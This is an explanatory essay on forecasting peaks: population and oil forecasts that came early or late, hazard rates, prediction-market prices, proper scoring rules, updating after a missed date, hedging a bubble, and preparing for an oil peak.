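Yi Fuxian, a US-based researcher and longtime critic of China's population statistics, argued in 2019 that China's population had begun to decline in 2018. On the official figures he was three years early (a timing error of +3 years), but the error may be smaller. According to the Pew Research Center, some demographers think the peak came in 2021 or earlier, because local governments have financial reasons to inflate their numbers. These demographers rely on other evidence, such as the number of mandatory vaccines given to newborns. Forecasters who disagree with an official forecast can also face public attacks. Yi (2022) recalls that the head of the statistics bureau accused him on national television of creating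 rumours, and that the website of People's Daily ranked his conclusion third among the year's top ten rumours.

For the world as a whole, the UN has moved its date earlier as well, but other forecasters disagree widely:

| Forecaster | Made | World peak | Population at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | 2019 | After 2100 | More than 10.9 billion |
| Study in *The Lancet* | 2020 | 2064 | 9.7 billion |
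| United Nations | 2022 | 2086 | 10.4 billion |
| United Nations | 2024 | 2084 | 10.3 billion |
| US Census Bureau | 2026 | 2092 | 10.6 billion |
| Wood Mackenzie | 2026 | 2053 | 8.9 billion |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick | 2026 | 2056 | 9 billion |

The UN dates come from Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024), and the 2020 figures from IFLScience's *World population expected to drop for first time since Black Death*. The Census Bureau published its date in *World Population Day* (2026). The consultancy Wood Mackenzie gives its date as a possibility in *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026). The last forecast is by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, reported in 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). They estimate that the world's fertility rate may already have fallen to about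 2.2 or below, and they found no clear sign that fertility has lastingly stabilised in any country.

All seven forecasts are still open. The UN's revisions suggest that its earlier dates for the population peak were too late, but this isn't proven, because births could recover. A decade before the 2024 edition, the UN gave about a 30% chance that population would peak this century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion* (2024). MediaOne Online's *World Population To Reach 10.3 Billion In 2080s* reports that the UN had raised the chance to about 80% by 2024.

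The forecast dates for peak population differ by almost forty years because the forecasters disagree slightly about how fast growth is slowing. World population is growing by about 0.85% a year. If that rate falls by 0.014 percentage points each year, the peak is 60 years away, roughly when the UN expects it. If it falls by 0.028 points each year, the peak is 30 years away, as Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect.

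Official population forecasts are not always too late, either. In 2009 Germany's statistics office projected that the population, then 82 million, would shrink to between 65 and 70 million by 2060. Immigration has since raised it to more than 83 million.

### Official oil forecasts that were too high

While Campbell and his colleagues were predicting an early peak, government agencies expected oil output to grow faster than it did. Resilience's *Previous long-term government, industry oil forecasts badly overestimated supply* (2012) compares three agency forecasts from 2000 for total output in 2010. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) expected 93.2 mb/d, the IEA 95.8 and the US National Intelligence Council about 92. Actual output was 87.1 mb/d, so the forecasts were 6% to 10% too high. The EIA also expected a price of about $28 a barrel after inflation, but the average was $79.61.

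Their forecasts for 2020 missed by more. In *Carbon Emissions Set to Rise Steadily with Fossil Fuel Use*, the IEA projected that oil use would grow from 76 to 115 mb/d, about 2.1% a year, and the Energy Information Administration projected nearly 113 mb/d. The pandemic makes 2020 an unfair year to judge by, but oil use was only about 100 mb/d in 2019 and has still not reached either forecast.

These errors are about how much oil would be produced, not when production would peak. Both agencies expected total output to keep growing throughout the period, and it did, apart from recessions and the pandemic. They missed the plateau in conventional crude after 2005 and the high prices that came with it. Deffeyes's forecast of crude output in 2019 was about a fifth too low, while the IEA's projection for the same year was about an eighth too high. The IEA was closer on the amount and right that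 no peak was near, but an airline that had planned for $28 oil would still have paid much more than it expected.

In the Resilience article, Kurt Cobb complained that all three forecasts were wrong in the same direction. The criticism is fair, but the three agencies shared many assumptions, and he chose forecasts from a single year to support a case for limited supply. He also urged caution about the agencies' new hopes for fracking, but American crude output has since more than doubled.

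### Do announcers err early and extrapolators late?

The cases on both sides suggest that people who announce tops are early, while people who extrapolate trends are late or miss the top. Part of this is true by definition. A forecaster who predicts a top within two years can't be late by more than two years but can be early by fifty. One who forecasts continued growth can be wrong about a top only by missing it. The pattern is evidence about forecasters only if their errors are larger or more frequent than the odds alone would produce.

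The recession study counts both kinds of forecast. In April of the year before the one being forecast, private forecasters predicted a fall in output 13 times and were wrong 8 times, or 62%. They predicted growth 1,293 times and were wrong 148 times, or 11%. Predictions of a fall were wrong much more often, but someone who collected only failed warnings would miss 148 of the 156 errors. The warnings were still informative, because recessions followed 5 of the 13, three times the normal rate. The economist Paul Samuelson joked in 1966 that the stock market had predicted nine of the last five recessions, but professional forecasters were much more cautious about predicting one.

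In 2000, the IEA forecast oil use by extending its past growth, and the figures were too high. The agency later projected peaks in coal use and carbon dioxide emissions, with dates that were too early. Because one agency made both kinds of error, this counts against the idea that outsiders are alarmist and official bodies are complacent. But the IEA also changed its methods and staff over those years, and some of the later dates depended on policies that governments did not carry out.

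The evidence that trend-extenders miss turning points is firmer, because An and colleagues included every year for which they had forecasts. But their evidence covers recessions rather than lasting peaks, and only forecasts made up to two years ahead. The examples from China and the official oil forecasts were selected, and someone could easily have selected different ones, as the German example shows.

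The evidence that people announce peaks and crashes too early comes mostly from famous failures and from lists that leave out anyone who gave no date. Greenwood and colleagues used a systematic sample of industries whose share prices had doubled, but a rule that flags shares while they are rising can only be early or on time. The eleven oil forecasts in the earlier table were all about the world's oil, so they are not eleven independent tests. The best evidence that some of the bias is real comes from simulations like those of Sandberg and colleagues, in which every forecast was counted and the fitted ceilings were still too low on average. But simulations can't show how much of the error in a forecast like Campbell's was due to the method.

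World population will eventually be a cleaner test, because forecasters on both sides have published dates well in advance. If the rule holds, population will peak after the 2050s, when Wood Mackenzie and the two economists expect it to, and before 2084, the UN's date.

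## How to state and use a forecast of a top

Forecasters can't be certain when a top will come, but they can state their uncertainty in a form that others can check and act on. The forecasts that have caused the most trouble gave a single date, with no indication of how likely it was or what would change it.

### Giving odds instead of a date

The simplest honest way to state the timing of a top is as a hazard rate. At a hazard of 15% a year, the top has a 15% chance of coming within one year, 39% within three (1 − 0.85³) and 80% within ten. The median wait is 4.3 years, but saying only "about four years from now" would hide the 20% chance that growth lasts more than a decade.

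These odds assume that the top will come eventually. That is a safe assumption for oil, but a share boom may level off without a crash. If the chance that the boom will ever end in a crash is only 80%, the odds fall to 12%, 31% and 64%. A forecaster who gives the chance of a crash separately from the odds on its timing lets readers see which one they disagree with.

A constant hazard is only a starting point. *ForesightFlow* (2026), a proposal for detecting inside information in prediction markets, uses one because it needs a single number and assumes no knowledge of the timing. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026) found that a single rate fitted to a mixture of quick and slow regulatory decisions matched neither kind. A hazard averaged over share booms and oil fields would also fit neither. A forecaster who has reason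 to expect the risk to change should give a hazard for each year, such as 1% now and 15% in ten years for a fuel whose growth is slowing.

Traders on Polymarket, an online prediction market, buy contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens by a deadline, so the price is roughly the probability. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) studies groups of contracts on the same event with different deadlines. On 21 February 2026, a week before the United States struck Iran, a contract for a strike by 28 February cost 20 cents. The contract for 31 March cost 63 cents and the one for 31 December cost 75 cents. Dividing 20 by 75 gives a 27% chance that a strike, if it came that year, would come within the week. The prices also imply a 54% chance of a strike in March if February passed without one. Traders thought a strike that year was likely but doubted it would come within the week,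 which the price of the first contract alone would not show.

Fan and colleagues measured the prices' advantage over two simple forecasts. The forecast of whether an event would happen was based on how often events with similarly distant deadlines had happened. The forecast of when it would happen took the market's own probability that it would happen at all and spread it evenly over the remaining days. Only about an eighth of the prices' advantage concerned timing, and the margin of error for that part included zero. One day before the first news reports, prices implied at least even odds for 56% of unscheduled geopolitical events, but for all 51 central-bank decisions, whose dates everyone knew.

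For most of the events with several deadlines, the date implied by prices one day before the event was too late, by a median of 18 days. The sample contained only events that were about to happen, which left the forecasts almost no room to be early, so this result doesn't contradict the early bias in forecasts of tops. In 21 of 57 cases, traders had at some point in the preceding months given at least even odds that the event would happen by a deadline that it then missed.

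Prediction-market prices can be especially misleading when the deadline is distant. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) calculates that an event with a true chance of 5% over two years would trade at about 11%, mainly because traders earn no interest on the money they tie up.

### Saying what would move the date

A higher oil price can delay the top by making poorer deposits profitable, or bring it forward by leading drivers to buy electric cars. New supply, refinancing and policy changes can also move a top by years. A forecaster should name the few factors that matter most and say how each would change the date.

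*Peaking of World Oil Production*, a 2005 report for the US Department of Energy by Hirsch, Bezdek and Wendling, listed "wildcards" that might ease the problem of a peak, including larger reserves in the Middle East and new giant fields. But it concluded that higher prices and better technology were unlikely to raise conventional output dramatically after the peak, because they had not done so in the lower 48 states. One of the technologies it cited was horizontal drilling, which companies soon combined with fracking to more than double American oil output. The conclusion may still hold for conventional oil, but anyone who applied it to all oil would have missed the largest change of the next twenty years.

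A forecaster can turn such a list into numbers by making conditional forecasts. Suppose a boom depends on borrowed money. The forecaster estimates that its hazard of ending is 10% a year if lenders keep refinancing the debts and 40% if they stop, and thinks there is a 70% chance that they will keep refinancing. The overall chance of a top in the first year is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40%, or 19%. Once it is clear what lenders will do, the forecaster can change the estimate to 10% or 40% without needing a new theory.

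This also shows which part of a forecast has failed. If lenders stop and the boom still lasts five more years, the forecaster gave that only an 8% chance, so the 40% hazard was probably too high. The 10% figure remains untested. But the condition has to be specific enough to check, such as "if China keeps its present subsidies for electric cars until 2030". "If governments stay on course" would leave room for the same argument that followed the IEA's scenarios.

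### Scoring a date, a range and a hazard

A proper scoring rule is one under which forecasters get the best average score by stating the odds they really believe. For dates, statisticians often use the continuous ranked probability score:

score = ∫ (G(t) − A(t))² dt

Here G(t) is the forecast probability that the top has come by time t, and A(t) is 0 before the actual top and 1 afterwards. The score adds up the squared gap between the two over time, so a lower score is better. If time is measured in years, the score for a forecast of a single date is the number of years by which it missed.

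The table compares three forecasts made at the same moment.

| Forecast | Score if the top comes after 5 years | After 15 years | After 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 5 years from now | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Within 10 years, every date equally likely | 0.8 | 8.3 | 18.3 |
| Hazard of 15% a year | 1.2 | 6.8 | 16.0 |

The exact date scores best if it is right, but much worse than the others if the top is late. All three forecasts score poorly if the top takes 25 years, but the hazard does best because it gave a long wait some probability. Over many tops with a true hazard of 15%, the exact date would average 4.3, the range 3.3 and the hazard 3.1. A ten-year range is therefore almost as good as knowing the true odds, at least when it is in roughly the right place.

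The logarithmic score is a harsher rule. It depends on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and the penalty is infinite if that probability was zero. If the top comes in year 15, both the exact date and the ten-year range receive an infinite penalty. A forecaster who gives a range should therefore say how likely the top is to fall outside it.

Forecasters should also keep a record of every revision, with the reason for it and the odds of a top by the same fixed years, such as 2030, 2035 and 2040. Without that record, readers can't see that the date has slipped when someone says "within five years" every January. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) explains that the odds for a fixed deadline should fall as time passes without the event. With a constant hazard, a 30% chance at the start of the year of a top by the end of it should drop to 16% by the middle if no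 top has occurred.

We can score yearly forecasts by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the top comes that year and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster gives a 15% chance every January and the top comes in the tenth year, the average score is 0.093. Announcing a top every year would average 0.9, and ruling it out every year would average 0.1. One boom is enough to show that the yearly announcements were poor forecasts, but it barely separates the 15% forecasts from always ruling out a top, so comparing those two requires a record covering many industries or countries.

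Even a proper scoring rule can encourage early forecasts, depending on when the forecasts are scored. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, point out that a forecaster who predicts an event "by 2040" can be proved right next year but not proved wrong until 2040. A forecaster who prefers earlier rewards therefore has a reason to overstate the odds.

One study used questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website that awards points as soon as an outcome is known. It compared 775 questions that could only be settled on a fixed date with 798 about events that could happen at any time before a deadline. Regular forecasters gave an average probability of 79% to events of the second kind that happened 70% of the time. Their forecasts on the fixed-date questions were much closer to the actual frequencies.

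The bias looks real, but impatience probably doesn't fully explain it. To report 79% when they believed 70%, forecasters would have to value points from an early "yes" about 60% more than points awarded at the deadline, even though they typically forecast only about four months ahead. Hoga and Lehmann argue that forecasters weren't simply misjudging the odds, because forecasts were too low when the question asked whether something would *not* happen. But people who overestimate the chance of change, or forget to lower their odds as a deadline approaches, would produce the same pattern.

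Hoga and Lehmann's preferred remedy works whatever the cause. An organiser can ask whether oil output in 2035 will be at least 5% below its highest earlier level, instead of asking when it will peak, and score everyone in 2036. Asking the same question about 2030 and 2040 recovers much of the information about timing. The drawback is that forecasters have to care about a score they won't receive for ten years.

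### What a missed date should change

When a predicted date passes without a top, the forecaster can say that the top is still coming. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) lists this "off-on-timing" defence among the standard ways forecasters protect their beliefs when a forecast fails. The defence is sometimes correct, and how far it holds depends on the odds the forecaster originally gave.

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a boom will crash within eight years, with each year equally likely, and a 20% chance that it will never crash. Each year then starts with a 10% chance. After four years without a crash, the remaining outcomes are a crash in the next four years, which had a 40% chance at the start, and no crash, which had a 20% chance. The chance that the boom will ever crash has therefore fallen from 80% to 40/60, or 67%, while the chance of a crash in the next year has risen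 from 10% to 10/60, or 17%.

The forecaster should therefore be less sure that a crash will ever come but more worried about one next year. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes the same effect in someone waiting for a bus that may not be running. Whether the risk for next year rises depends on how the forecaster spread the odds of a crash over the years. If booms that do crash had a constant hazard of 15% a year, the chance of a crash at some point would fall from 80% to 68%, but the chance for the next year would also fall, from 12% to 10%.

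The more confident a forecaster is about the date of a crash, the more a missed date should lower their belief that the crash will happen. If the forecaster had put 95% of the crash probability into the first four years, and those years passed without a crash, only 4 percentage points would remain for a later crash, against 20 for none. The probability of any crash should then fall from 80% to 17%, so it would be hard to defend the forecast as wrong only about the timing.

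Oil is different because the finite stock makes an eventual top practically certain. A missed date is no reason to doubt that the top will come, but it should lower confidence in the stock estimate, the curve or whatever else produced the date. After 2005, Deffeyes could still reasonably believe that oil output must eventually peak, but he had less reason to trust the rule that it would peak when half of 2.013 trillion barrels had been produced.

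### Trading without knowing the date

Suppose a trader sells shares short at 100 when their industry first looks like a bubble. The price rises 30%, the average further rise that Greenwood and colleagues found before a crash, and then falls 40%, from 130 to 78. The trader gains 22 before fees, but is down 30 at the peak. A trader who can afford to lose only 25 must close the position at 125 and misses the crash.

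Someone who owns the shares can sell some of them or buy a put option, which is the right to sell at a fixed price until a set date. In the table, the option costs 15, a plausible price for volatile shares, and gives the right to sell at 100 within the next two years. The figures leave out interest and any resale value of the option. In the last column, the boom takes the price to 146 and no crash follows.

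| Position | Gain or loss at 130 | At 78 after the crash | At 146 with no crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short sale of 100 | −30 | +22 | −46 |
| Option alone | −15 | +7 | −15 |
| Keep all the shares | +30 | −22 | +46 |
| Keep half the shares | +15 | −11 | +23 |
| Keep all the shares and buy the option | +15 | −15 | +31 |

The option limits the loss to its price, so no broker can force the trader out. But a six-month option that expired when the shares stood at 130 would have been worthless, and the trader would have had to buy another. Options suit people who fear a very deep crash but don't want to miss a large further rise. In this example, an owner who holds the option until it expires does better than one who sold half the shares only if the price ends below 70 or above 130.

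Repeatedly buying options has been expensive over long periods. *Pathetic Protection* (Israelov, 2019) found that put options usually reduce losses less effectively than simply holding fewer shares, unless the buyer times the purchase and expiry precisely. According to Cambridge Associates, an investment consultancy, nearly thirty years of systematic buying produced 35% of the stock market's return with about 75% of its risk. An investor who kept three quarters of the money in shares and the rest in cash would have taken about the same risk and earned roughly three quarters of shares' extra return over cash.

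Selling half the shares gives up 15 at the top and 23 if the boom never ends. Clients may still leave a fund manager who does this, as they left Julian Robertson, but nobody can force the investor to reverse the decision at the worst moment. Selling half is usually the most sensible of these choices for someone who is fairly confident that there is a bubble but has no idea when it will end.

### Preparing for an oil peak

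Hirsch and colleagues asked how early the world should start preparing for a peak whose date nobody knows. Their answer depended on how slowly people replace equipment. Replacing half of America's cars, for example, would normally take 10 to 15 years and cost $1.3 trillion.

They assumed that output would rise by 2% a year to a peak of 100 mb/d and then fall by 2% a year, while demand kept growing by 2%. Ten years after the peak, supply would be about 82 mb/d and demand 122, a gap of 40 mb/d. An emergency programme of efficient vehicles, fuel made from coal and gas, oil sands and better recovery from old fields could save or produce 15 to 20 mb/d after ten years. The results depended on when it began:

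- If it began at the peak, the world would be short of fuel for more than two decades.
- If it began ten years earlier, shortages would start about a decade after the peak.
- If it began twenty years earlier, the world might avoid shortages throughout the period studied.

The argument for a long lead time is sound, but the gap is exaggerated. Demand wouldn't keep growing by 2% a year while prices soared, and Hirsch and colleagues acknowledged that they had left this response out. They also expected about 90% of the programme's effect to come from substitute fuels, and did not count on electric cars because batteries were then too poor. A government that followed the plan in 2005 would have built many coal-to-liquids plants before shale oil and electric cars became available.

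Preparing too soon can be very expensive. Bezdek, Wendling and Hirsch (2006) estimated in a follow-up, *Economic Impacts of U.S. Liquid Fuel Mitigation Options*, that a twenty-year American programme would require more than $2.6 trillion of investment to save or produce 44 billion barrels. That is about $59 a barrel before running costs, and they warned that the investment could easily double. Even if the country eventually needed all the plants, building them ten years later would reduce the present value of their cost by 39% at a 5% interest rate.

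The United States had already tried something similar after the oil shock of 1979, when Congress set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to help companies make fuel from coal and shale. It was supposed to bring production to 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. Oil prices began to weaken in 1982, companies withdrew, and the government closed the corporation in 1986. The sponsors of one plant, Great Plains in North Dakota, defaulted on a $1.5 billion federal loan. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the plant later made money, but only because its new owners had bought it cheaply and its customers had signed contracts at above-market prices.

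Hans Landsberg argued in Resources' *The Death of Synfuels* that the synfuels programme should have aimed to learn how to make the fuels rather than to produce a fixed amount by a fixed date. This is a good rule when the date of a top is unknown. A government can pay for research, a few trial plants and the permits for more, then expand if the hazard rises. This approach shortens the time needed to respond without committing most of the money.

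### Can a range be too wide to use?

Even a forecast as wide as "some time in the next 40 years" can guide decisions. If every year is equally likely, the top has about a 1% chance of coming within six months, so a short-seller who can hold out for only that long should not make the trade. The chance that it comes within ten years is 25%, which is high enough that a government that needs ten years to prepare should seriously consider starting.

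That decision depends on the chance of a top within the time needed to prepare. Suppose preparation would prevent all the damage from a top in the next ten years and would be wasted otherwise. At a hazard of 5% a year, the chance of a top in that time is 40%, so preparing is worthwhile if the damage would be more than 2.5 times the cost of preparing. At 2% a year, the chance is 18%, and the damage would have to be more than 5.5 times the cost.

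Resilience's *Napping on the railroad tracks* (2007) draws a stronger conclusion from the uncertainty, which is that policy should depend on the worst case rather than the central forecast. It takes this argument from the writer Nassim Taleb, and advises peak-oil pessimists to give wide margins of error while still urging early preparation. The advice about margins is good, but planning only for the worst case ignores both its probability and the cost of preparing, so it could justify almost any expense.

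A range is too wide when its two ends call for different actions. Suppose the hazard could be anywhere from 2% to 10%. If the damage would be three times the cost of preparing, a government should prepare at 10% and wait at 2%. More research on the hazard would then be worth paying for, and so would cheap measures that make sense at either figure. If the damage would be ten times the cost, the government should prepare at both ends, and a more exact forecast would not change its decision.
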